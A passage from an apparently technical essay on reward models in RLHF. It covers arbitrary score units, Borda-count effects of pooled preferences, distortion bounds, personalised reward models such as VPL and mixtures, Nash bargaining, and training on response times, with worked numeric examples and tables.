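The unit of the score is also arbitrary. It depends partly on the noise in the labels, because the formula divides utility differences by the noise scale. It also depends on how long training lasts. If each training pair has only one label, a large network may learn to order every pair correctly. Doubling all the scores then lowers the loss, so the gaps between scores keep growing until the developers stop training or penalise large scores.

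An arbitrary unit that scaled all gaps equally would preserve the ratios between them. But a penalty on large scores shrinks some gaps more than others, as the priors did in the earlier example of unanimous choices. A reward model may therefore learn a larger gap for a flaw that appears in thousands of training pairs than for an equally serious flaw that appears in ten.

If the Bradley–Terry model were correct, more data would bring the score gaps of a suitable neural network closer to the true ones. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* proves this convergence, but it is slow for near-certain preferences because their choice probabilities saturate.

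### Uses that need only the right order

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) offer a general test of whether such ambiguities matter. The test is whether all the reward functions that fit the data equally well lead to the same result in the intended use. If they do, the data are sufficient for that use, even though they don't identify the true reward function.

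The framework of Skalse and colleagues shows that noisy answers to comparisons can be more informative than perfect ones. If an annotator's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, her answers reveal the sizes of the differences in reward as well as the ranking, because she makes more mistakes when the differences are small. Answers without mistakes would reveal only the ranking. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing every comparison many times. Preference datasets with one label per pair don't meet the second condition.

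*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* argues that a reward model needs only what it calls order consistency, which means that better responses get higher scores. This is enough if the developer generates, say, 16 responses to a prompt and shows the user the highest-scoring one, because cubing all the scores would not change which response comes first. The paper therefore proposes an alternative to the Bradley–Terry loss, in which an ordinary classifier is given each response separately and predicts whether it won its comparison. The classifier's scores are meant to give the same order as Bradley–Terry scores, but the gaps between them are different, because each score is the log-odds of beating a randomly chosen opponent.

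The paper also proves that a model that agrees with nearly all the noisy labels must order most pairs correctly. This guarantee requires agreement with more than 85 per cent of the labels. In the paper's numerical examples, annotators label between 67 and 84 per cent of pairs correctly, so even a model that ordered every pair correctly would agree with too few labels for the guarantee to apply. A model may still learn the correct order from such labels.

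Knowing the order of preference among outcomes isn't enough to choose between actions when their results are uncertain. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an AI system that must choose between a safe action with a mediocre result and a risky one that usually turns out well but is occasionally catastrophic. If success is worth 1, catastrophe is worth 0 and the risky action succeeds nine times in ten, its expected value is 0.9. The system should take the risk if the mediocre result is worth 0.8 but not if it is worth 0.95, even though the ranking of the three results is the same in both cases.

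Training a language model raises the same issue, because the model samples its responses at random and the penalty keeps it from always giving the best one. Suppose it starts out giving three responses equally often, and the penalty has a weight of 1. If the responses score 0, 1 and 2, the best trade-off between score and penalty is to give them 9, 24 and 67 per cent of the time. If they score 0, 1.9 and 2, the shares are 7, 44 and 49 per cent, so the second response is almost as common as the best one, although the ranking of the responses hasn't changed.

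The relative sizes of the score gaps on different prompts also matter. If two responses to each prompt are equally common before training, training raises the better one's share to 98 per cent when the gap is 4 and to 73 per cent when it is 1. If the second prompt is a medical question and the reward model has underestimated the gap, the trained model will still give the worse answer about a quarter of the time. Developers can compensate for the arbitrary unit of the scores by adjusting the weight of the penalty by trial and error, since doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving that weight. But no single weight can correct the ratio between the two gaps.

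| Use of the scores | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several responses to a prompt | Which response comes first |
| Comparing two language models on the same prompts | The ratios between gaps, across prompts |
| Training a language model with a penalty | The ratios between gaps, within and across prompts |
| Applying one cut-off to all prompts | The gaps and a common zero |
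| Adding up people's welfare | The average of people's utility differences, in a shared unit |

Without the penalty, only the order of the scores would matter for training too. Raheja and Pochhi explain that the model would then always give the highest-scoring response, however small its lead. They describe this as a failure because the model ignores minority preferences and its responses become less varied.

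### Testing the gaps

One way to test a reward model is to check its calibration. Among new pairs whose scores imply an 80 per cent chance that annotators prefer the first response, annotators should prefer it about 80 per cent of the time. One label per pair is enough, because the test averages over many pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* notes that neural networks can classify accurately and still be overconfident, and an overconfident reward model would exaggerate the gaps between scores. Good calibration would show that the score gaps match the choice rates of the annotators as a group, but it wouldn't show how strongly any of them felt.

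Kaufmann and colleagues criticise calibration error as a measure of preference strength because it combines errors about the direction of a preference with errors about its size. Their alternative is the correlation between the absolute values of the true and predicted utility differences. It equals 0 if the model has learned nothing about size and 1 if the sizes of the predicted differences are exactly proportional to those of the true ones. This is closer to what a bargaining rule needs, but calculating it requires the true utilities, which are available in simulations but generally not in real datasets.

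Another useful check would be to retrain the reward model from a different random start. After subtracting the average score for each prompt and putting both models' scores on the same scale, one could compare the ratios between score gaps. Disagreement would show that the labels don't determine those ratios. Agreement would be harder to interpret, since two copies of the same network may generalise in the same way for reasons unrelated to annotators' preferences.

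### One score for many people

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer response *a* to response *b* by a utility difference of 3, and the other 40 per cent prefer *b* by 10. Assume that their utilities share a unit and that everyone has a noise scale of 1. The first group chooses *a* 95 per cent of the time and the second almost never does, so *a* gets 57 per cent of all choices. The reward model scores *a* 0.29 higher than *b*, but on average the annotators prefer *b* by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2.

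| Minority's preference for *b* | Rate of choosing *a* | Score gap in favour of *a* | Average utility difference in favour of *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 0.75 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 59% | 0.37 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 57% | 0.29 | −2.2 |
| 100 | 57% | 0.29 | −38.2 |

The score hardly changes once the minority's preference is strong enough to make their choices nearly unanimous. A score gap of 0.29 would also pass any test of calibration, because it correctly predicts that 57 per cent of choices will be for *a*. Training a language model on the score magnifies the error. If the language model starts out giving both responses equally often and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, it ends up giving *a* 95 per cent of the time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that strong optimisation can turn small errors in combining preferences into large ones in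 this way.

When there are more than two responses, the pooled scores rank them by Borda count, as in the earlier example of duplicated responses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning*, assuming unlimited data and a model that can give any response any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, roughly as follows.

1. At the lowest possible loss, a small change to one response's score makes no difference. This requires the response's average predicted win rate to equal its average observed win rate.
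2. All responses face the same set of opponents, and raising a response's score raises its predicted win rate against every opponent. A higher score therefore always goes with a higher average predicted win rate.
3. By step 1, a higher score also goes with a higher average observed win rate, which is the Borda count.

The proof doesn't assume that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, so the result holds however much annotators disagree. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. This can be a sensible compromise, but it can also favour bland responses.

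Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well-off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which aids students from low-income families, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Suppose 80 per cent of users gain 0.1 each from reading something else and the rest lose 5 each. If users always pick what they prefer, the other content scores 1.39 higher than information about the grant, even though it leaves users worse off by 0.92 on average. Fitting the scores to users' numerical ratings by least squares would instead have produced the average utilities.

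Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose three annotators rank three responses in the order *b*, *a*, *c* and two rank them *a*, *b*, *c*. The average win rate is 80 per cent for *b* and 70 per cent for *a*, so *b* scores highest. But if the two who favour *a* falsely claim to prefer *c* to *b*, the rate for *b* falls to 60 per cent and *a* comes first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues make disagreement visible by training models that give each response a range of possible scores instead of one number. They tested this on data where some labels rewarded helpful answers and others rewarded refusing harmful requests. The ranges showed where the two aims conflicted. Being cautious about responses with a wide range made the preference model much less likely to favour answers to disguised harmful requests. A wide range is a useful warning that people disagree,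 but it can't show whether a minority's preference has a strength of 10 or 100, because the labels would be nearly identical in both cases.

### How much welfare pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the result can be. In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the log-odds of her choices are *β* times her utility differences. A large *β* means that people choose consistently. They define distortion as the highest average utility any permitted language model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the model that training produces, in the worst case. If each person provides only one label, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

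(*β*/2) · (1 + e^(−*β*)) / (1 − e^(−*β*)).

This is 1.08 when *β* is 1, about 2.5 when *β* is 5, and 5 when *β* is 10.

An example shows where the 5 comes from. Suppose there are very many possible responses, and 1 per cent of people give one of them, *y*, a utility of 1 and the others 0. Everyone else gives *y* 0 and the others 0.002. When *y* is compared with another response, the 1 per cent almost always choose it, and everyone else chooses the other response 50.5 per cent of the time. Overall, *y* wins half of its comparisons, as does every other response. The labels therefore don't distinguish *y* from the others, although its average utility is 0.01, about five times their average of 0.002.

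Information is lost because the link function is curved. With a linear link that reached 0 and 100 per cent at differences of −10 and 10, the annotators in the earlier example would choose *a* 39 per cent of the time overall. That is 11 points below 50, which corresponds exactly to the average difference of 2.2 in favour of *b*. The middle of the logistic curve is nearly straight, so if people's choices are noisy enough to stay in that region, the pooled rates closely reflect average utilities. A large crowd of noisy annotators can therefore indicate average welfare better than a crowd of consistent ones.

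Standard RLHF can have more distortion than the unavoidable minimum. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, its distortion is at least about *β* and at most proportional to *β*². When training must keep the model close to the original, the distortion can grow exponentially with *β*, and it has no upper limit if the developers choose the comparison pairs in certain ways. This is probably because the constraint makes training depend on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order. Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use scores. It searches for a mix of responses that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other permitted mix, and its distortion stays close to *β*/2 in all these settings.

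These are worst cases, so they don't show how much welfare is lost with real chatbots. The theory also assumes a shared unit, a shared zero and equal noise, none of which choices alone can establish. But it shows that collecting more labels isn't enough if each comes from a different person. Chatbot Arena has thousands of comparisons per model, but it still combines users with different preferences in a single Bradley–Terry model.

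### When no single score fits

Pooled preferences can also form cycles. In Condorcet's example, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that no scores can fit such a cycle. Each majority has log-odds of 0.69, which add up to 2.08 around the cycle, but the differences between scores around a cycle must add up to zero. If all pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three responses the same score, so the reward model predicts an even split for every pair despite the two-to-one majorities.

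A reward model that can't tell some responses apart may never encounter such a cycle. Dong and colleagues therefore split its excess loss into a part that comes from treating different responses as the same and a part that comes from preferences no set of scores could fit. Giving the model a more detailed representation of each response reduces the first part but can increase the second. In experiments with jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The higher loss at greater detail probably reflects limited data or imperfect training, since the model could ignore the extra detail and so its best possible fit shouldn't get worse. This matters for inferring the strength of preferences because the gap between two scores can depend on how finely the network distinguishes other responses.

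Halpern and colleagues report that the developers of many prominent systems replace annotators' individual answers with a majority vote before training. A pair of responses that splits annotators 51 to 49 then gets the same label as one that splits them 99 to 1. A reward model trained on these labels ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote (the Copeland rule), regardless of the size of each majority.

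### Is it enough that behaviour improves?

One defense of reward models is that their scores were never meant to measure anyone's utility. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model matters only through the language model it helps to train. If people prefer the chatbot trained with the reward model to the earlier version, errors in the differences between scores may seem unimportant, just as a teacher's marks can help students improve without measuring exactly what they know.

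The defence works best when annotators broadly agree and the developers check the results as they go. They need to check because a score can be misleading even when everyone wants the same thing. Raheja and Pochhi report that, as the language model moves away from its original version, the learned score typically keeps rising while the true quality of the responses rises at first and then falls. Fresh comparisons between the old and new models can show developers when to stop training.

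The defence is weaker when people disagree, because the usual evidence of improvement is another set of pooled choices. In the example with *a* and *b*, a chatbot that switched from *b* to *a* would win 57 per cent of comparisons with its predecessor and make people worse off on average. Similarly, most users of the college chatbot would prefer the version that leaves out the Pell Grant. Testing on more users would only strengthen the developers' mistaken belief that the preferred version is better.

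A pooled score can't be used for Nash bargaining either, because the Nash product requires separate measurements for Ana and Ben, and a reward model trained on both their choices produces only one number for each response. If Ana prefers *x* as consistently as Ben prefers *y*, the two responses get the same score, just as they would if both were indifferent.

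## Reward models fitted to individual people

Training a separate reward model on each person's choices isn't practical, because training takes tens of thousands of comparisons and few people would answer more than a few dozen questions. Researchers instead train most of the network on everyone's comparisons and add a small part for each person, which they can estimate from a handful of that person's answers.

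### A latent vector for each user

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) represent each user by a latent vector, a short list of numbers that the model infers from the user's answers. Their method, variational preference learning (VPL), can be applied to chatbots.

1. The user compares between two and eight pairs of responses from a fixed set of survey questions.
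2. A language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding. A second network, the encoder, takes these embeddings and the user's choices, and outputs a normal distribution over latent vectors. The less the answers reveal about her tastes, the wider this distribution should be.
3. The reward model takes a latent vector drawn from the distribution and the embedding of a new response, and outputs that user's score for the response.

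Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to raise the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to each user's labels. It also penalizes latent distributions far from a prior shared by all users. A new user only has to answer the survey questions, without retraining the model.

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users. In one data set, two users agree on the best and worst of four kinds of pet but disagree about the middle two. The other data sets are based on UltraFeedback, which scores chatbot answers on several attributes, and each user cares about one attribute, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table shows how often the models predicted a user's choice correctly.

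| Users | Language model | Pooled Bradley–Terry | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | GPT-2 | 95% | 100% |
| Pets, only pairs the users disagree on | GPT-2 | 63% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two users | GPT-2 | 50% | 75% |
| UltraFeedback, two users | Llama 2 7B | 47% | 76% |
| UltraFeedback, four users | GPT-2 | 53% | 61% |

The pooled model does no better than guessing for the two UltraFeedback users because Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which they agreed, and when two users always disagree, any single score is right for only one of them. The results show that a few answers are enough for VPL to tell such users apart, but its advantage would probably be smaller on ordinary data, where people agree about many responses. When all users had the same preferences, VPL did only as well as the pooled model.

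### Types of people and shared reward functions

Another design assumes that people belong to a few types. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, train a separate language model for each type without knowing who belongs to which. Their algorithm needs to know which choices came from the same annotator, and it alternates between two steps:

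1. For each annotator, calculate the probability that she belongs to each type, given all her choices.
2. Retrain each type's language model on everyone's comparisons, weighting each comparison by the probability that its annotator belongs to that type.

Suppose there are two equally common types of annotator, one that picks a detailed answer over a concise one 80 per cent of the time and one that does so 20 per cent of the time. An annotator who picks one detailed answer has an 80 per cent chance of belonging to the first type. If she picks three in a row, the odds that she belongs to it are 64 to 1. The algorithm outputs a language model for each type and the probability that each annotator belongs to each type. A type's score for a response is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under that type's model to its probability under the original model. Two people assigned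 to the same type with certainty get identical scores, even if their tastes differ somewhat.

Chidambaram and colleagues seek a single model for everyone that minimises the largest regret of any type. A type's regret is how much it loses, by its own scores, under that model compared with its ideal model. Comparing regrets across types already requires a shared unit, because doubling one type's scores doubles its regret.

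PAL, LoRe and their successors treat differences in taste as a matter of degree. Each person's score is a weighted sum of reward functions that everyone shares:

*r*(*y*) = *w*₁*r*₁(*y*) + *w*₂*r*₂(*y*) + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ(*y*).

For example, the functions might measure relevance, informativeness and style, and a person who cares mostly about style would have a large weight on the style function. Training fits the functions and weights together to make everyone's labels as probable as possible. For a new user, the functions stay fixed, and logistic regression on her choices estimates only the *k* weights. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) uses a looser version, in which each user has her own function of a few hidden features of the items.

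A few comparisons give only a rough estimate of even one weight. If the responses in each pair differ by one unit on a single function, the standard error of its weight is at least 0.7 after eight comparisons and at least 0.14 after 200. A weight estimated at 1 after eight comparisons could easily be 0 or 2.

### What happens to an inconsistent user

These models are fitted to predict choices, which depend on utility differences divided by the noise scale. The personal part of the model can therefore reflect a person's noise as well as her tastes. Suppose Ana and Eva both prefer detailed answers by a utility difference of 2, but Ana has a noise scale of 1 and Eva has a noise scale of 4. Ana picks the detailed answer 88 per cent of the time and Eva 62 per cent. A score gap of 0.5 predicts Eva's choices best, so she looks almost indifferent. In a model with shared reward functions, all her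 weights are a quarter of what they would be if she were as consistent as Ana. A mixture model might assign her to a type that chooses nearly at random.

An inconsistent user who has given only a few answers may look average instead. Such a user would seem indifferent on questions that divide the population, but would seem to have a clear preference wherever most other people do. Poddar and colleagues tested the effect of inconsistency by flipping some of the answers the encoder used. With a quarter of them flipped, VPL still predicted choices better than the pooled model. With half flipped, the answers contained no information about the user, and VPL did only as well as the pooled model.

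*Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) assumes instead that each pair has one true preference and that annotators differ only in how often they get it wrong. An annotator who disagrees with the others on 40 per cent of pairs would then count as careless, whereas a personal reward model might treat her as having different tastes. Dong and colleagues, like the method DARC, give each annotator her own utilities but use one noise scale for everyone.

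Prediction accuracy can't settle which interpretation is right, because it only measures whether the model gets the direction of each preference right. UltraFeedback's attribute scores show how much better one response is than another for each simulated user, so a stricter test could check whether larger differences in these scores lead to larger gaps in the personal scores. But if the simulated users always pick the response with the higher attribute score, their choice frequencies contain no information about strength, and any success would depend on how the network generalises. It would be more convincing to have real people compare some responses and separately rate how good they are, then fit the model to the comparisons and check its score gaps against the ratings.

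### Putting users on the same scale

Poddar and colleagues noticed that different latent vectors produced scores on vastly different scales, which made it harder to train one system to serve all users. They illustrate this with a pair of options that could score 100 and 50 or 50 and 0 without changing the probability of any choice. The gap is 50 in both cases, so the example shows only that the zero point is arbitrary. The scales can differ because some users choose more consistently than others, or because a large gap and an even larger one fit near-certain choices almost equally well.

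Their solution is to replace each raw score with a win rate, the average probability that the user would prefer the option to others in the data. Win rates always lie between 0 and 1, and in a simulated maze they worked better than raw scores for training an agent to go where each user wanted. Dividing each user's scores by that user's mean score worked very badly, probably in part because the mean depends on where the scores' arbitrary zero is set.

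Comparing strengths of preference by win rates assumes that equally consistent choices reflect equally strong preferences. It also limits how strong any user's preferences can appear, since no win rate exceeds 1. Win rates can also distort the ratios between one person's gains, which raw scores would preserve if her noise scale were constant. Suppose Ana's raw scores are 0 for disagreement, 1 for *y* and 2 for *x*, so her gain from *y* is half her gain from *x*. The table shows her win rates against three sets of other options.

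| The other options all score | Disagreement | *y* | *x* | Gain from *y* / gain from *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 88% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 12% | 27% | 50% | 0.39 |
| 4 | 2% | 5% | 12% | 0.29 |

In the original bargain with Ben, *y* has the larger Nash product if this ratio is above a third. With the last set of options, *x* would have the larger product, although Ana's raw scores haven't changed.

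### Why one comparison per person is not enough

A mixture model has to discover what types of people exist, and one comparison per person may not reveal this even with an unlimited number of people. Chidambaram and colleagues prove it with a simple example. Half the population prefers detailed answers with log-odds of *t*, and the other half prefers concise answers with the same log-odds. The overall rate of choosing the detailed answer is

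½ · 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)) + ½ · 1/(1 + e^*t*) = ½.

The rate is 50 per cent for every value of *t*, so the labels would be the same whether people disagreed strongly, disagreed mildly or didn't care. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) notes that researchers did not fully understand when mixtures of Bradley–Terry models are identified, even with exact choice probabilities.

Adding a third option can reveal how strongly people disagree. Suppose people choose between a detailed, a medium and a concise answer. The utilities of these answers are 2, 0 and −2 for half of the population and −2, 0 and 2 for the other half. Under Luce's formula with a noise scale of 1, the detailed and concise answers each get 44 per cent of the choices, and the medium one gets 12 per cent. If everyone were indifferent, each answer would get a third. The medium answer's share falls as the disagreement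 gets stronger.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem by Fox and others to show that, under some conditions, choices among three options identify the whole distribution of types. The theorem assumes that scores are weighted sums of known features and that noise follows the logit model. The weights it identifies are still divided by each person's noise scale. The compromise effect, which makes people choose a middle option more often, could also bias this method's estimates by making a divided population look less divided.

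In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) study people who always choose the option they prefer. Each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. The weights form a vector of length 1, called the person's type. Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the average type, and therefore the response with the highest average utility. With two features, we can see why by picturing each comparison as an arrow from the rejected response to the chosen one.

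1. If one person answered every possible comparison, her arrows would fill the half of a circle centred on her type. Their average would point in the direction of her type.
2. This average would have the same length for everyone, because every type has length 1.
3. If many people each answer one random comparison, the average of all their arrows therefore approaches a fixed multiple of the average type.

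This result is compatible with the finding that pooled choices can't reveal average utility, because it assumes that every type has length 1. Someone who cares ten times as much as Ana about everything gets a vector of the same length, so the "average utility" weights everyone equally. The result also requires comparisons in every possible direction, so developers must be able to generate suitable pairs of responses.

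One comparison per person reveals the average type but not how types vary. Suppose half of one population wants detailed answers and half wants concise ones, while nobody cares about formality. In a second population, half want formal answers and half want casual ones, while nobody cares about detail. One question offers a choice between a detailed, formal answer and a concise, casual one. Another offers a choice between a detailed, casual answer and a concise, formal one. Both populations split evenly on both questions. But if each person answers both, members of the first population pick the detailed answer twice or not at all, while members of the second pick it exactly once.

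The difference affects the Nash product. Suppose a very detailed answer gives half of the first population a gain over disagreement of 3 and the other half a gain of 1, while everyone in the second population gains 2. The average gain is 2 in both populations, but the product for two people is 3 × 1 = 3 in the first, taking one person from each half, and 2 × 2 = 4 in the second. Halpern and colleagues use the same numbers to show that a sum of utilities ranks the two outcomes equally, while a product ranks the equal distribution higher.

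### Asking the same person again

Asking the same people a question more than once also helps separate lasting disagreement from inconsistency. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three ways an even split between two responses can arise. Everyone may choose at random, half the people may always choose one response and half the other, or nobody may have a preference but the form may require a choice. These cases can't be told apart if the labels don't record who gave them.

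Saravanan and colleagues code the two choices as +1 and −1. If a person's average answer is *m*, the expected product of two independent answers from her is *m*². Averaging *m*² over people and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives the variance of *m* across people, which they call persistent disagreement. This equals twice the difference between how often two people disagree with each other and how often one person disagrees with herself. If two people disagree 50 per cent of the time and one person disagrees with herself 20 per cent of the time, persistent disagreement is 0.6. These rates would occur if half the people picked the first response 89 per cent of the time and the other half picked it 11 per cent of the time.

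Letting people abstain shows how many have no preference or don't want to answer. Saravanan and colleagues tested their formulas only on synthetic data, and a real person's second answer to the same question may not be independent of the first. If people remember their first answer, they will look more consistent than they are, and persistent disagreement between people will look larger. Even accurate repeated answers show only how much people's choice rates differ, not how strong their preferences are.

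| What each person provides | What it can identify | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison | The average type | Weighted features, no noise, types of equal length |
| Two different comparisons | The whole distribution of types | The same |
| One comparison with "strong" and "weak" preferences | The whole distribution of types | The same, with a known threshold for "strong" |
| One choice among three options | The whole distribution of types | Weighted features, logit noise, varied options |
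| The same comparison twice | How much choice rates for that pair vary between people | Independent answers |

### Populations and identified people

We can know how preferences are distributed in a population without knowing which preferences a particular person has. For example, the ranges of scores from Siththaranjan and colleagues' models don't show who likes a response. Similarly, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes MixDPO, a method that learns how sensitivity to preference differences varies across a population. *The Sign Estimator* proposes a way to estimate what a population prefers overall, on the grounds that standard training gives too little influence to strong preferences.

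Knowing how preferences are distributed across a population can be enough to choose one chatbot for everyone. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), the best single model maximises the average reward across types of user, but developers can't learn that average without some information about the annotators. Ge and colleagues also show how to approximate a population's Nash welfare, defined as the average logarithm of utility. But a mediator between Ana and Ben has to know how much each of them gains from each option, because swapping Ben's gains from two options can change which option has the larger product of Ana's and Ben's gains.

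To learn personal scores, developers need data that link several choices to the same person. Ge and colleagues note that preference datasets typically don't keep annotator identifiers. This would often be easy to fix because, as Poddar and colleagues point out, annotators tend to work in batches. The PRISM project collected feedback on language models that can be linked to the people who gave it, and Kaufmann and colleagues' data on chatbot comparisons identify 227 annotators. But Poddar and colleagues wrote in 2024 that realistic preference data from diverse users did not yet exist at scale, so they simulated theirs.

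### Using personal scores in a bargain

Suppose a mediator has separate reward models for Ana and Ben. Measured from the disagreement point, Ana's true gains are 4 from *x* and 1 from *y*, and Ben's are 1 from *x* and 3 from *y*. We assume that their utilities share a unit and that Ben's model measures his gains correctly. The table shows the effects of different errors in Ana's model.

| Error in Ana's scores | Her gains from *x* and *y* | Products for *x* and *y* | Sums for *x* and *y* |
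|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 and 1 | 4 and 3 | 5 and 4 |
| The model ignores that her noise scale is 2 | 2 and 0.5 | 2 and 1.5 | 3 and 3.5 |
| The model moves her halfway to the average user | 3 and 1.5 | 3 and 4.5 | 4 and 4.5 |
| The model scores disagreement 1 too low | 5 and 2 | 5 and 6 | 6 and 5 |

With no errors, *x* has both the larger product and the larger sum. As in the earlier example of Ann and Bob, ignoring a constant noise scale changes which option has the larger sum, but not which has the larger product. An error in the score for disagreement changes only which option has the larger product, because it adds the same amount to both sums but changes the ratio between her gains from *x* and *y*.

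The third error comes from shrinkage, the same pull towards the average as in hierarchical diffusion models. In the table, the average user gains 2 from each option. The more people vary, the less the model should pull each person's estimate towards the average. If *s*² is the variance of a weight across people and *e*² is the error variance of an estimate from Ana's answers alone, her answers should count for about *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²) of the final estimate. For a weight with a variance of 0.5, eight of the most informative comparisons would give her answers half the influence, and 200 would give them 96 per cent.

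Shrinkage makes predictions more accurate on average, so it is sensible for a chatbot predicting what a new user will like. In a bargain, it replaces part of Ana's claim with an average person's. The problem is worst for people with unusual tastes who have given few answers. Unlike noise, shrinkage can change the result under either rule, because the average person's gains have different ratios from Ana's.

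A mediator could detect the problem by drawing many latent vectors from Ana's distribution and computing the products for each draw. If *x* has the larger product in 60 per cent of the draws and *y* in the rest, Ana hasn't answered enough questions to settle the bargain, provided that the model's uncertainty is accurate. Poddar and colleagues have a method for choosing questions that should reveal the most about a user's latent vector, and in simulated tasks it achieved the same performance with half as many questions. For a bargain, it would be better to choose questions that help determine which option has the larger product, such as direct comparisons of each option with disagreement.

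The model also needs a score for the disagreement point. If Ana and Ben are choosing a shared chatbot's answer, disagreement might mean that it gives its default answer, which the reward model can score. But if they would each have to use a different chatbot, there may be no text to score. The mediator could describe that outcome in words and ask both of them to compare it with possible agreements, since comparisons between agreements alone don't measure how good any of them is relative to having no deal. A win rate of zero can't replace this score, because an option that Ana would never choose over the others may be far worse than disagreement.

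Ge and colleagues require all utilities to be positive for Nash welfare to make sense. For Ana and Ben, the mediator must first remove every option that either of them likes less than no deal. Otherwise, an option that gives Ana a gain of −2 and Ben a gain of −3 would have a product of 6 and beat both *x* and *y*, even though Ana and Ben would both prefer no deal.

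## Training reward models on direct signals of strength

A reward model fitted to one person's choices still has to infer how strong her preferences are from which responses she picked. Developers can also record a more direct signal of strength for each comparison and train the model to fit that as well. Researchers have tried this with response times, agreement between annotators, graded ratings and willingness to pay for the better response.

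### Response times and linear utilities

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, assume that an option's utility is a weighted sum of its features. For each pair of options, they divide the person's mean choice by their mean decision time. In the diffusion model, this ratio is proportional to the difference in utility between the two options. Linear regression then finds the weights that best fit the ratios, so answers about one pair also help to estimate the utility differences for other pairs. The usual method fits the weights to the choices alone by logistic regression.

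The table shows the number of answers needed to estimate the utility difference for a single pair with a standard error of 0.2. These numbers hold if the drift rate equals the utility difference, the boundary is 1 and the fixed part of the response time is known.

| Utility difference | Choice rate | Answers needed, choices alone | Answers needed, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 32 | 27 |
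| 2 | 98% | 350 | 52 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 19,000 | 100 |

Response times add little when a preference is weak, because the choices already vary enough to show its strength, but they can still distinguish between strong preferences when people almost always choose the same option. Li and colleagues point out two drawbacks of asking only about pairs that people like almost equally: people take longer to answer those questions, and nobody knows in advance which pairs they are.

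They tested the method on simulated choices and response times, generated by diffusion models fitted to each participant in three human data sets. These included 42 people's choices between food gambles and the snack choices of Clithero's 31 participants. The task was to find each simulated person's favourite option in a limited time, and using response times reduced errors in all three data sets. Failing to subtract the fixed part of the response time made little difference. A formula that also corrects for caution did well less consistently, but finding one person's favourite doesn't require that correction, because her caution doesn't affect how her options rank.

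The method needs several answers to each pair. With only one answer, the ratio is 1 divided by the decision time, with a minus sign if the person chose the second option, so a few very fast answers can dominate the estimate.

### Allowing for errors in predicted times

Preference datasets usually record only one choice per pair. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) therefore train a second model to predict the mean decision time *t* for each pair. If the choice *Y* is coded as +1 or −1 and the boundary is 1, the mean choice equals *rt*, where *r* is the score gap. The simplest loss is therefore (*Y* − *rt*)². But if the predicted time is 10 per cent too high, the estimated gap is about 9 per cent too low.

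Their own loss adds a correction:

[*Y* − (*T* − *t*)*ρ* − *rt*]²,

where *T* is the observed decision time and *ρ* is a rough first estimate of the gap, for example from choices alone. Suppose the true gap is 2 and the true mean time is 0.48 seconds, but the timing model predicts 0.53 seconds. The simple loss gives a gap of 1.82. With a first estimate of 1.6, the corrected loss gives 1.96. On average, *T* − *t* is the error in the predicted time, and subtracting it times *ρ* removes most of the error it would cause in the gap. The error that remains is proportional to the product of the errors in *t* and *ρ*, so it disappears if either of them is right.

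For linear utilities, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error in estimates from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the utility differences, while the error of their method grows only polynomially. Their loss also performed better than the simple loss and the choice-only loss in experiments, including one with Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images. In that experiment, they treated an existing reward model's scores as the true utilities and simulated all the choices and response times with the drift-diffusion model.

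The correction deals with errors in the predicted times, but it still relies on the diffusion model's relation between choices, times and utilities. It also assumes that everyone has the same reward function and the same boundary, so the preferences of more cautious annotators will still look too weak.

### Using only the order of response times

ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, makes a weaker assumption. Within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator, faster answers should tend to reflect stronger preferences, but the exact relation can be anything. Training has three steps:

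1. Sort the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest.
2. Add an imaginary comparison with a score gap of 0 at the end of the list.
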